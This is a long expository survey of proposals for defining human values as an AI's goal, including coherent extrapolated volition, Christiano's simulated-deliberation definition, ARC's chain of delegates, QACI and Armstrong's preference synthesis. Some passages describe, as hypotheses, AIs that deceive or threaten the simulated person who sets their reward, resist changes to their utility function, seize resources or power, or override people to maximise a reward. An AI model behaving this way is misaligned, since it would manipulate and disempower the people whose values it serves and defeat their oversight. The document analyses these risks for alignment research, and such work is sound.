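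Smith's boldest condition was convergence, which a desire meets only if every possible being who met the other conditions would share it. He starts from an individual's desires, as Brandt does, but this condition removes whatever is peculiar to the individual, so he ends up nearer to Firth. He now thinks his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who examine each other's premises carefully, yet one ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, who judges acts by principles people could justify to one another. To show that one of them had reasoned from bad premises, Smith would already have to know what is desirable, which is what the argument was meant to establish. He hopes to replace that argument with one based on the nature of agency. David Sobel and Connie Rosati have raised separate doubts about whether a single adviser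 could compare all the lives a person might lead.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky had a more practical aim than the philosophers. He wanted an initial instruction for a very powerful AI, and he writes that the result would have no moral authority. His definition, which he calls poetic, is a single sentence about what humanity would wish for under eight conditions.

The first two conditions, that we "knew more" and "thought faster", cover Fred's diamond and the teddy bear. (Yudkowsky stretches "faster" to include "smarter".) The next condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". For example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but the real cause is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky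 therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, his word for what a person would want after extrapolation. Another condition is that we "had grown up farther together", because people who made all their decisions alone in a padded cell would miss the influences that make people kinder to each other.

Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to count "where [it] converges rather than diverges", so if the future depends on decisions humanity hasn't made yet, the AI should leave the options open. He also wants it to count where our wishes "cohere rather than interfere". A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this isn't a simple majority vote. He thinks there are reasons to expect agreement, since many disputes rest on factual mistakes, and hatreds tend to cancel out while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

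The remaining conditions apply to the process itself. Our wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so only the desires we want to count should count. For example, the AI has to settle whether Fred wants his hatred included before it can work out his volition. Our wishes should also be "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", which allows the process to rewrite or replace itself.

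Yudkowsky introduces three quantities to describe how an extrapolation can go badly, though he calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can narrow it down further, your volition has spread.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you would not want a banana once you had one, but would complain indignantly if you didn't get one, your volition is muddled.
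- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self. At a short distance you would readily agree. At a medium distance you would need a long education before it became obvious. At a long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

Each of these creates a different problem for summarising the result as a utility function. Muddle means the person has no stable ranking for a function to represent. Spread leaves us with several possible functions and a probability for each. Distance has no effect on the function, because two people could arrive at the same U even if one would accept it today and the other would find it baffling.

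Yet Yudkowsky wants distance to affect what the AI does. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. If that value is 100 on some common scale, and cheesecake is otherwise worth nothing, then filling the world with it has an expected utility of 80, which could easily beat everything we now enjoy. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not do this, although it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Distance and spread should weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". (By the end of the essay he regards such rules as something humanity might choose to adopt, and is less sure that they belong in the initial process.)

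Yudkowsky also insists that the process is only a starting point, meant to find out what humanity would want in its place. That might be a different way of extrapolating wishes, a constitution, or no AI at all. He worries that programmers will write their favourite moral principles into a machine, get them wrong, and be unable to fix them, because a machine that maximises a constant utility function won't let anyone change that function. If people's volitions are too chaotic, the AI is supposed to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. He accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and thinks it would be a serious mistake to force a more definite answer.

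A utility function is at most one possible output of coherent extrapolated volition, which could also decline to give an answer. A utility function can't represent that refusal, because giving every history the same number would express indifference and let the AI do anything. Shah's construction could assign 1 to every history in which the AI follows Yudkowsky's process, but that function would only restate the process. Yudkowsky also remarks that human psychology doesn't use utility functions, so this formalism is already somewhat mismatched with how people decide.

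### Eight people who might be mistaken

Carlsmith lists eight people whose present attitudes seem mistaken, or at least could be. We can sort them using the contrast between Fred's two questions.

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred | Wants his puppy, Doggo, to be happy | Learns that Doggo is a robot with no consciousness, and stops caring |
| Betty | Feels passionately about a cause | Learns that her passion comes from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice, and rejects it |
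| Cindy | Tries to increase people's average welfare | Learns what this view implies, and tries to increase total welfare |
| Denny | Is inclined to buy a $10,000 piano, though he knows the money could save several lives | Imagines those lives vividly, and wants to donate |
| Ernesto | Is stuck under a boulder and doesn't want to cut off his hand, though he will otherwise die | Reflects calmly, and wants himself to do it |
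| Francene | Prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York | Sees that she keeps losing money, and ranks them New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |
| Giovanni | Thinks that he may not let a child drown to save his suit, that he may buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, and that the cases don't differ morally | Decides that the cases do differ |
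| Harriet | Wants her co-worker to suffer, and wishes she didn't | Loses the desire |

Carlsmith considers only Alfred's case a straightforward one of choosing the wrong means. Alfred's utility function gives a high number to histories in which a puppy enjoys itself, and he wrongly believed that his trips to the park brought about such a history. When he learns the truth, his probabilities change but his utility function stays the same. This assumes that he cared about Doggo as a conscious animal. If he had come to love Doggo whatever Doggo was, the news would give him no reason to stop the trips.

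Betty's change could be corrective or substantive. If she wants to do good and took her enthusiasm as a sign that this cause was a good one, she has lost some evidence, and the correction works as it does for Alfred. But if she cared about the cause for its own sake, she has learned nothing new about it. She drops a value because she dislikes where it came from, which is a substantive change. For any change of mind, we could invent a utility function that fits the person both before and after. Betty's could value supporting a cause only if she came to it for respectable reasons. To call her change corrective on that basis, we need evidence that she already had this preference before she found out about Beatrice.

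Cindy's trouble is with what her principle implies, since she has no false beliefs about the world. If a million people suffer so much that each has a welfare of −10, adding another million at −9 raises the average to −9.5. She would have to call this an improvement, even though the total falls from −10 million to −19 million. If she had cared about total welfare all along, giving up her principle would correct a mistaken theory about what she already valued. But total welfare has implications that she may dislike just as much. It can favour an enormous population with lives barely worth living over a smaller one that flourishes. If nothing in her present attitudes settles which implication is worse, she has to decide that through reflection.

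If Denny had underestimated how terrible it is for a family to lose a child, vividly imagining it corrected a belief. But he may have known exactly how terrible it was and now simply feel it more. In that case, the weight he gives to lives relative to pianos has changed, and so has his utility function. The result would presumably also depend on how vividly he imagined thirty years of evenings at the piano.

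Ernesto fits neither category neatly. He knows how to save his life, and if he wants to live more than he wants to keep his hand, his values don't need correcting either. Fear prevents him from acting on them. A fixed U could already rank the histories correctly, so his case is close to a corrective one. But this assumes that his calm preferences are his real ones and that his frightened preferences are interference. Most people would accept that about a man under a boulder, but they might be less willing to accept it about grief or romantic love, which calm reflection might also weaken.

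With Francene, the change is clearly substantive. Her circular preferences violate Transitivity, so no utility function over the three holidays represents them. She can break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each reversal gives a different ranking:

- New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles, if she reverses her preference for Los Angeles over New York
- San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York, if she reverses her preference for New York over San Francisco
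- Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco, if she reverses her preference for San Francisco over Los Angeles

Carlsmith stipulates that she would choose the New York ranking, but the other rankings would stop her losing money equally well. She would still have to settle the gaps in her ranking by deciding which gambles to accept, as Ada did.

Giovanni faces a similar choice, because any two of his three convictions are consistent. He could give up the claim that the cases don't differ, and then he may go on buying suits, or he could give up the claim that buying suits is permissible, and then he owes a great deal of money to distant children. He could also decide that he may let the nearby child drown. Harriet has to choose between a desire and a meta-preference, and she could end the conflict by ceasing to mind her own cruelty. Carlsmith asks why the meta-preference should take priority, since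 both are her desires. Part of Yudkowsky's answer for Fred and Steve was that the wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger with time, but that is a prediction about Fred, and Harriet might develop differently.

Carlsmith contrasts people like these with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written the goal of maximising paperclips into a "utility function slot". We could make Clippy far more knowledgeable and intelligent, and check the slot to make sure its goal hadn't changed, but we wouldn't need to idealise Clippy to find out what it values, because we could just read the slot. Carlsmith assumes that humans have nothing like this slot, but allows that others may dispute this. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the part of the brain responsible for deliberate, goal-directed choice might contain something like a hidden utility function, which cruder habits stop us from following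 consistently. If they are right, some of the substantive cases may be corrective after all. However, they single out this part of the brain because its valuations are the ones we might endorse on reflection, so they still need some idealisation to explain why its function is the one that counts.

The difference affects whether anyone could notice a mistake. If a procedure left Alfred indifferent to real puppies, we could detect the error by comparing the result with his original utility function. Francene didn't start with a utility function, so we have nothing to compare her new one with.

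## Proposals that define utility as the output of a simulated deliberation

Francene could resolve her circular preferences in several ways, and the preferences themselves don't determine which result to accept. One response is to specify exactly the conditions under which she reflects and accept whatever she concludes. If we can mathematically describe Francene, her tools and the time she has to think, then her final verdict is a definite mathematical object, even if nobody ever works it out.

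Christiano's essay on Arbital leaves the phrase "idealized process of reflection" undefined, though he had already tried to define it mathematically. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) describes one person, gives her an imaginary computer of unlimited power, and uses her answer to define a goal for an AI.

### A brain, a computer and a number

The definition represents the person as H, a mathematical model of her brain. Researchers would record data from her brain with neuroimaging, and H is the model that a search through all possible models would select as the best explanation of the recordings. Nobody has to carry out this search, which would take far too long, because the definition only requires it to have a definite result.

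Many models fit any finite set of recordings. If the recordings cover Ada's responses to ten thousand sentences, one program that fits them lists those responses and gives one fixed reply to everything else. Another works roughly as her brain does, so it also predicts how she would respond to sentences she has never heard. Christiano's rule is to take the simplest model consistent with the data, in the hope that a program that works like Ada is shorter than the list. Unlike proposals that try to infer a person's values from her behaviour, this step only predicts what she would do next. It doesn't have to separate her values from her mistakes, and H will make the same mistakes as Ada.

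The computer is called T. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the 2012 online discussion where he presented the proposal to other researchers, Christiano suggests that T could be a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) or a formal specification of Python with unlimited memory. H types in a program, T returns the result however long the calculation is, and H reads it and types again.

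Christiano expects that H would start by using such a computer to make herself an extremely pleasant place to work. She could then make colleagues by copying herself, emulating other people, or simulating worlds like Earth and reconstructing people from them. Together they could take as long as they liked to decide what should happen in the real world.

A typing error could also leave the definition without a result, because if H accidentally runs a program that never stops, she waits forever. Stopping every program after a fixed time, such as a million years, would prevent this, but Christiano wants H to be able to run calculations of any length eventually. One reader suggested keeping the limit and adding an instruction that checks whether a given program would ever halt. T doesn't have to be a real computer, so it could include this instruction even though no real computer could carry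 it out in every case.

When H has finished, she outputs one number, and U is that number. Christiano's U takes no input. The brain data and the rules of T fix its value completely, just as the definition of π fixes its billionth digit, so nobody can increase U. One participant in the discussion misread U as a function that takes a description of the universe and returns a number between 0 and 1, as the term "utility function" suggests.

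An AI can nevertheless treat U as a goal, because H can use T to simulate the AI. Suppose the AI must choose between protecting people and making paperclips. H works out which option the AI's program selects, and outputs 1 if it protects people and 0 if it makes paperclips. The AI doesn't know the value of U, but it can reason that U is 1 if its program selects protection and 0 otherwise, so it protects people. The AI has no causal effect on H, but it takes into account that her output depends on the program it is running. An AI can only reason this way if its decision theory lets it consider every place where its program appears, as in the updateless decision theory that Christiano discusses.

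H may well use a utility function over universe histories to choose her number, but she doesn't have to. As in Shah's construction, she can get whatever behaviour she wants by rewarding exactly that behaviour with a 1. In Christiano's example, she might encourage the AI to replace itself with a very different sort of agent, which needn't maximise anything.

Another participant doubted that a real number could express everything H might need to say about the alternatives. H does have to choose the number carefully, because the AI will weigh risky plans by the expected value of U. She has to know which gambles she would accept, as Ada did with her three histories, even though the definition doesn't include von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

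### What the mathematics leaves to the person

Christiano thought his definition was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" standard, meaning that an AI could pursue it unrestricted without obviously causing a disaster. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and he told readers they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values. But its precision made objections easier to state, and he saw some merit in leaving philosophy to people who weren't facing a possible catastrophe.

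The mathematics supplies only two of the improvements that idealisers usually ask for, time and computing power. H has to correct her own false beliefs, imagine things vividly, resolve her conflicts, find good company and decide when to stop. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a reply from the same period, objects that Christiano formalised a safe way of outsourcing the extrapolation to simulated people but left out how they would do it. It proposes instead that neuroscientists identify the human decision procedure, which would then be idealised by its own criteria. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* counts the same omission as an advantage, because Christiano's design assumes less about the nature of morality than the one in the talk. Leaving these steps out appeals to anyone who doubts that we know enough to write them down, but it makes the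 result depend heavily on H.

One reader of the 2012 proposal imagined kidnapping someone and shutting him in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question. After ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that H could make her surroundings as pleasant as she liked. But a person with complete control over her surroundings might start by creating an attractive companion, move on to purer kinds of pleasure and never return to the question. If she did work on it, she would have to build a society, keep it productive, and prevent everyone's values from drifting, including her own. A reader called this far too hard for one person. This early stage looks like the weakest part of the design, because H is most likely to make serious mistakes while she has unlimited power and nobody to correct her. Her early choices could also affect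 everything that follows, so slightly different starts might lead to different utilities.

H's moral views might also change if she discovered that she was hypothetical. Christiano says that his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change if he discovered that he was in a hypothetical situation. If H came to care a great deal about such people, she might refuse to simulate worlds like Earth, since that would mean simulating their wars and diseases.

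Suppose that Ada's values, after full reflection, are partly selfish, and she wants good things to happen to Ada on Earth. H is selfish in the same way, but she wants good things to happen to H. Since H chooses the number, she could reward the AI for looking after simulated people instead of biological ones. A utility function over histories could specify that Ada on Earth is the one who matters, but only if H were willing to write it that way. The reader who raised this problem notes that it also affects other forms of indirect normativity, including coherent extrapolated volition.

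### Whether an AI could use the definition safely

The AI is meant to form reasonable beliefs about U rather than calculate it. The write-up argues that this could be enough, because an AI that can follow any reasoning that people can will know to avoid whatever people suspect would score badly under U, such as torturing humans.

One participant attacked this argument by changing the definition so that the AI gets a cryptographic hash of the brain data instead of the data itself. A cryptographic hash is a short string of bits that anyone can compute from a file, but that nobody can feasibly turn back into the file. The new definition of H starts by searching all possible files for the one that matches the hash. This produces the same H and U as before, and people can still say that U probably assigns low utility to torture. But an AI with only the formal definition can't recover the data,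 so it can't learn anything about the person. Even with the original data, it might not have enough computing power to build a usable model of her.

Christiano answered that the AI could use the models that people have of one another, or simply ask people. His critic replied that the AI would need some understanding of people before it could do that, and that we can't give it a formal definition of torture. The hash argument shows that a precise definition can be useless to an agent with no other information. The argument is weaker if the AI has already learned about people from their writing and knows how its goal came to be written. The AI would still have to connect the H in its goal with the humans it knows about, and Christiano wasn't sure that it could. He also worried that an AI that assumes some random program generates its environment might conclude that it was living in a simulation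 run by someone with perverse motives.

An AI that knew little about U might also try to find out more regardless of the consequences. It might convert a large part of the universe into computers to estimate the output of H and T, even though it wouldn't have to run them. Another participant thought this unlikely to destroy us, since an AI clever enough to see that it should take over the world for H's sake would probably also see that it should do so without harming anyone. This argument depends on the AI understanding people's likely objections before it gains the power to ignore them.

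Wei Dai, another participant, worried that the AI might influence H. The AI is trying to maximise U, and persuading H to output a large number may be easier than doing what she wants. It can't send her a message, but if she simulates the AI, she will see whatever its program would write, and an AI cleverer than H might write something that deceives or threatens her. Wei Dai at first considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever H was supposed to produce.

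Someone replied that the AI can't influence people who don't listen to it. The simulated people should take no input, and they should not run this AI on their computer, just as they should not run any other dangerous AI. Wei Dai accepted the point. But if U is a single number, an H who never finds out what the AI does can't make that number depend on it, so the AI has no reason to prefer protecting people to making paperclips. H could avoid this by writing down a utility function over histories without looking at the AI, and leaving the AI to apply it. Christiano preferred to let H and her colleagues simulate the AI once they were powerful enough to do so safely, though H would then have to judge when that was. They could even watch the AI reasoning about them while they decided on its reward.

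### Delegating to people who will exist

Christiano later said he changed his definition mainly because even an AI capable of acquiring power might be unable to reason about something so abstract. He also worried, to a lesser degree, that hypothetical people living very unlike us might reach bad conclusions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, sketched a replacement in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). The paper is mainly about how to get an AI to report truthfully what it knows, for example whether a diamond is still in a vault or someone has put a picture of it in front of the camera. In the appendix, ARC assumes that an AI can answer clear questions like this one, and asks how the answers could guide it towards a good distant future that nobody alive today could evaluate.

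Ada isn't asked to evaluate it. She looks only at the next 24 hours. Suppose the AI can either lock her door tonight or leave it unlocked. Ada asks it what tomorrow's Ada would be like in each case, and learns that one of them has eaten and the other has missed a meal. Other things being equal, she delegates to the one who has eaten. That delegate chooses a delegate for the following day, and so on for a long time, with the AI predicting everyone's choices:

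Ada → H₁ → H₂ → … → final delegate → action.

Each delegate chooses the next, who may be their own future self, someone wiser or even a machine. The early delegates only judge whether the next one is safe and well. Later ones should have learned enough to have opinions about the distant future. The AI takes the action today that it predicts the final delegate would like best.

Unlike H, these people live ordinary lives in futures the AI might really bring about, and the AI protects them. It can keep them safe, gather resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to decide what is moral, so it doesn't have to predict their eventual decisions. ARC argues that an AI seeking power for itself would need similar abilities, because it would have to plan for a long line of future copies that would use the resources it gathered. A well-intentioned AI of equal intelligence should therefore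 manage the extra task of understanding what keeps people safe.

Mistakes could still build up. If each day carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of an irreversible mistake, the chain would have only about a 3% chance of lasting ten years without one. ARC accepts the danger but points out that people already face it without AI, since their choices each day affect who they will be tomorrow. The comparison is fair, but it suggests only that the procedure is no worse than ordinary life, and the idealisation was supposed to be better.

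Manipulation is harder to handle, because Ada might look at tomorrow's Ada and notice nothing wrong. ARC imagines a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips and designs a ten-second advertisement that leads its viewer, five years later, to devote herself to making them. ARC tentatively proposes comparing the person Ada becomes with the others she could have become. If Ada doesn't care which of a thousand advertisements she sees, and 999 of the resulting Adas think that filling the world with paperclips would be bad, the AI should distrust the one who disagrees.

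ARC then gives a counterexample to its own rule. If people slowly went mad in any air slightly different from ours, most of the atmospheres the AI could consider would produce a mad Ada, and the rule would favour the mad Adas' opinions. To avoid this, the AI has to prefer conditions like those humans are adapted to, which is a substantive judgement about what good reflection requires.

Christiano has also noticed that a delegate might become wise enough to see that something in her past was a mistake, but keep quiet because, if she spoke up, the AI would choose a different past and she would never exist.

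ARC doesn't present the definition as fully precise or necessarily desirable. For instance, it leaves open how to combine the opinions of several possible delegates when the future is uncertain. The definition formalises little more than the rule for passing on authority and leaves all the idealising to the delegates. Like Christiano's U′, the result ranks actions without assigning a number to every universe history.

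### A different question in the same world

In 2023, Leake and Persson, who worked at the AI alignment organisation Orthogonal, proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which is again defined in exact mathematics but leaves the person in her ordinary surroundings. Before anyone launches the AI, someone stores a long string of bits, which could be random, on a computer as a "question", and a person later stores an answer. The definition uses the answer she would have given if the computer had contained a different question, such as a request for a good way of scoring actions.

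To state this mathematically, Leake and Persson must first specify which world they mean. They consider all the universes that a computer program could generate, and give more weight to simpler ones. They then look for world states that contain the question and two very large files of observations. People make one file before the question exists and the other afterwards, but before they launch the AI. The files might include Wikipedia, the AI's own code and an explanation of the plan. Together, the files should identify our world, since few others would contain exactly the same strings in the right order.

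The next step is to change the question, using a pair of programs. The first separates the question from the rest of the world state, and the second combines the rest with a new question of the same length. In a tiny universe whose complete state is 00101101, for example, the question might be the middle four bits, 1011. Replacing them with 0110 produces the state 00011001. In our universe, the programs would need to capture how a particular computer's memory corresponds to its physical parts.

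Many pairs of programs might appear to work, but some would be misleading. Leake and Persson therefore give more weight to simple, fast programs, and to altered states that share more of their past with the original. They also favour states closest to the expected time, so that an attacker can't easily take over the process by copying the question elsewhere.

In the definition, the altered world then runs forwards until it contains an answer. The answer counts only if it carries a signature, a string of bits that people can compute but the AI and the programs that search for answers cannot. For example, computing the signature might require a quantum computer when the AI has only an ordinary one. Without the signature, a search program could output an invented answer as if the person had written it.

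Finally, the definition treats the answer as mathematics, so the answer must be a formula for a function that scores every action available to the AI. An instruction such as "Be kind to everyone" is not acceptable. The formula may contain further questions to the same person, so if she runs out of time, she can write one that means "ask me again, with these notes as the question, and use that answer". A series of short intervals can then add up to a very long deliberation. Every interval starts from the same person at the same moment, so she never grows old or strange during the deliberation, but she also gains no experience except what her notes can convey.

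Leake and Persson considered asking for a utility function over worlds or histories instead of scores for actions. They decided that this would only constrain the AI's space of actions, with no clear benefit such as making the result easier for the AI to guess. In their set-up, the AI acts only once, on a fixed set of observations, so it needs only a score for each action. They mention that utility functions might help the AI ignore cases in which it is inside a hostile simulation, but they don't see how. Their reasoning seems sound for a single action. However, the scores mix what the person values with what she expects each action to cause, as desirabilities do in Jeffrey's theory. To separate the two, she can write a formula that calculates each action's expected utility from a function over histories.

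The AI will be uncertain which universe it is in and where the question is located, so Leake and Persson combine the scores from different hypotheses, perhaps by averaging them. A critic worried about hypotheses in which something malicious controls the answers. Suppose these have a total probability of 5%, and scores run from 0 to 1. The trustworthy hypotheses give a good plan 0.80 and a slightly worse one 0.78, while the malicious ones give the good plan 0 and the worse one 1. The good plan then averages 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 and the worse one 0.95 × 0.78 + 0.05 = 0.791, so the malicious hypotheses decide the outcome despite their low probability. The critic suggested picking one hypothesis at random and following its scores, which gives a 95% chance of a trustworthy result but a 5% chance of complete malicious control. Leake and Persson mention that a bargaining rule could replace the average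 to make it harder for some scoring functions to threaten others.

The same critic found a problem with letting the person refer to the procedure in her answer. If she writes "one more than the number this query returns", no number can be the result. The underlying result is Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define truth for all its own sentences. QACI therefore needs a formula language that excludes such answers but still lets her question herself again.

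Compared with Christiano's definition, QACI formalises much more of how to find the person, change what she reads and interpret what she writes. She still has to work out what a good action is, and to decide which values to keep, whom to consult and when she has thought enough.

### Using a fallible process as a definition

Alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong objects to any definition of human values as the output of a simulated deliberation. Simulated deliberators might give in to social pressure, become twisted in their ideal environment, or choose a future that someone designed to look wonderful while hiding something terrible. We can describe these outcomes in advance and recognise them as failures. He argues that the result of the deliberation therefore can't be what we mean by human values, because then it would be contradictory to say that the deliberators got it wrong.

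Wei Dai asked how anyone could do better than a group of people trying as hard as they can, in ideal conditions, to work out what human values are. Another commenter added that the simulated people could guard against any failure we can foresee, because they can anticipate problems too. They could isolate part of their society, study it from outside and correct whatever went wrong.

Armstrong called this an almost completely general way of passing problems to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of these problems himself, and he didn't trust other people to think of them, or to do so before altering their own minds. Including many different people would help, but would also create more opportunities for harmful social pressure.

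His objection is convincing against anyone who says the output is good by definition, as Carlsmith's idealising subjectivist might. An engineer can make the weaker claim that the output is likely to be close to what is good, which can be true even if the process is fallible. Another participant defended simulated deliberation along these lines, arguing that the people inside don't need a finished theory of human values, only enough of the critical considerations at the start to discover the rest. Armstrong agreed, and added that a theory of values would be a direct way to supply some of those considerations.

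## Proposals that infer values from a mind and then repair them

Simulated deliberation needs no theory of what people want, because the simulated people work that out themselves. Other proposals start with such a theory and have an AI infer a person's current values, repair the contradictions and gaps in them, and use the result as U. The inference is hard even for an AI that can predict everything the person will ever do.

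### One policy, many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so an AI has to infer both what a person wants and how her wants lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that behaviour alone can't determine the answer.

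They describe a person with three mathematical objects. Her policy π fixes what she does in every situation. Her reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Her planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all her skill and all her biases. The AI knows π and has to find a p and an R such that

p(R) = π.

Suppose Ada walks to work when it is sunny and drives when it rains. Let R give 1 to each of these choices and 0 to the alternatives. A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, turns R into Ada's behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward function produces the same behaviour. The function −R gives −1 to Ada's choices and 0 to the alternatives, and an anti-greedy planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so it makes the same choices as Ada. In general, if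 −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

According to the first pair, Ada gets what she wants every morning. According to the second, she hates her journeys and always picks the worse one. An AI that believed this and tried to help would send her out walking in the rain. Under a third pair, every action has a reward of 0 and she would follow her routine whatever she wanted. Any reward function fits her behaviour, because we can always choose a planner that ignores its input and returns π.

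More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows Ada's whole policy. Ada can't settle the matter by saying that she likes walking in the sun either, because what she says is also part of her policy. A wrong guess could lead to a much worse result. Whatever the AI does, it falls short of the best result under some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

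Scientists usually resolve similar ambiguities by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. One may be a few symbols shorter, but there is no general reason to expect the shorter one to be the one we want, since a program that finds the lowest number is no longer than one that finds the highest.

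The crude pairs do even better. Applying p to R gives Ada's policy for any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The greedy pair, the anti-greedy pair and the pair with no wants add almost nothing to the policy, so they are close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any sensible account of a person is more complex than this. For instance, experimenters found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and that the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to say how large this bias is in every case. The claim that sensible accounts are more complex is only a conjecture, but the reversal is damaging even if the conjecture is false. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer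 is a single symbol.

People often agree about what others want and when they are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which can't be learned from observation alone, about what counts as a plausible goal or a mistake. An AI would also need some of these assumptions to infer human values.

Knowing how a person reasons may help identify their values. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house, which beats anything he could have except a pair of tens. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She might want his money and call because she thinks, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to seduce him by letting him win, and call because she thinks, from his confidence, that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action through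 different calculations. Anyone who could read the calculation in her head could tell which reward she had, provided they had correctly identified which part of her brain represents winning.

### What a complete record of behaviour leaves open

Christiano reached a similar conclusion by making the problem as easy as he could. In his "easy goal inference problem", the AI has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. It has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought researchers had made very little progress even on this version.

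His explanation is that the AI has to do better than the person, and accurate prediction isn't enough for that. A perfect model of Ada filling in her tax return makes the same errors as Ada. To improve on her, the AI needs a model of which parts of her behaviour are errors, and this model determines which parts the AI keeps. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought. Rewarding accurate predictions can train a predictive model, but it can't distinguish between two error models that predict the same behaviour and differ on which parts of it were mistakes.

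Simple error models work well enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational. Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city. He also doubts that a science of the brain would solve the problem. The most principled answer to what the brain is optimising may well be reproductive success, which isn't what anyone is looking for, or cognitive scientists might say that the question has no definite answer. His own definition of H avoids the problem by leaving it for H to solve.

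### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong tries to supply the missing assumptions. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring, while people provide the assumptions and the method for combining the results.

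The basic unit is a partial preference, a comparison that someone makes within her own mental model of a situation, usually between two possibilities that differ in one respect. Examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor and being reluctant to walk down an alley for fear of muggers. Armstrong's main normative assumption is that these comparisons count as her preferences, and he admits that nothing in the universe forces anyone to accept it. This assumption should rule out the interpretation in which Ada hates her journeys, because when she imagines getting soaked, she represents it as worse than staying dry.

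This works only if the AI can tell which brain activity represents rain and which represents "worse". Armstrong would check how well internal variables predict external ones. That seems promising for rain, which an observer can measure, but it is less clear what an observer could measure to identify "worse". An AI that confused "worse" with "better" would infer the reversed pair again.

At any moment, Ada is thinking about very few of the things she cares about. Armstrong therefore includes the comparisons she would make if someone asked her a question, which he calls a one-step hypothetical. The question could be about something new to her, such as whether a surviving tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. But it has to be short, and the first such question in perhaps a week, so that the AI learns her reactions without shaping them. Armstrong and Mindermann give a good reason for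 this caution, which is that if Ada pursues her goals imperfectly, an AI designed to maximise her reward function can gain by overriding her and turning her into someone who maximises it perfectly.

Next, the AI has to combine thousands of conflicting comparisons. Armstrong's *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), an earlier version of the idea, uses the example of someone who loves bacon and wants to stay slim. Each of her values has a weight, which measures how strongly she holds it, and an endorsement, which measures how far it supports or opposes a particular reward. To find how much a reward counts, the AI multiplies each value's weight by its endorsement of that reward, adds the results, and replaces any negative total with zero.

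Say that Ada likes bacon with weight 0.6 and wants to be slim with weight 0.5, and that a third value, "I don't want to worry about my weight", has weight 0.2 and an endorsement of −1 for slimness. Slimness then counts for 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and

U = 0.6 × bacon + 0.3 × slimness.

If each reward is 1 when she gets it and 0 when she doesn't, eating the bacon scores 0.6 and refusing it scores 0.3. (If the third value had weight 0.7, slimness would count for 0 and not −0.2, because not caring about your weight isn't the same as wanting to be fat.)

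A meta-preference can change the weight of another preference. Suppose Ada also thinks, with weight 0.4, that she cares too much about bacon. This reduces the weight of her liking for it from 0.6 to 0.2, so refusing the bacon now wins by 0.3 to 0.2. A strong desire can still survive a weak meta-preference against it. Other meta-preferences apply to the method, for instance by giving extra weight to simple values. The 2019 agenda handles the levels from the top down, so that each one adjusts only those below it. Meta-preferences that refer to themselves, or to each other in a circle, remain a problem.

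The same approach can resolve Francene's circular preferences. Suppose she prefers New York to San Francisco with strength 4, San Francisco to Los Angeles with strength 4, and Los Angeles to New York with strength 1. No three scores have all these gaps, but least squares, a standard statistical method, gives the closest fit, with scores of 2 for New York, 1 for San Francisco and 0 for Los Angeles. The strengths of her preferences and the choice of least squares determine this ranking and the gaps between the cities, although Francene never decided which preference to give up.

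For preferences about the kind of person someone wants to be, Armstrong suggests using a smoothed version of the minimum instead of adding. Under addition, scores of 10 for honesty and 0 for kindness are as good as 5 for each. Under the minimum, the first combination is worth 0 and the second 5, so more honesty can't make up for a complete loss of kindness.

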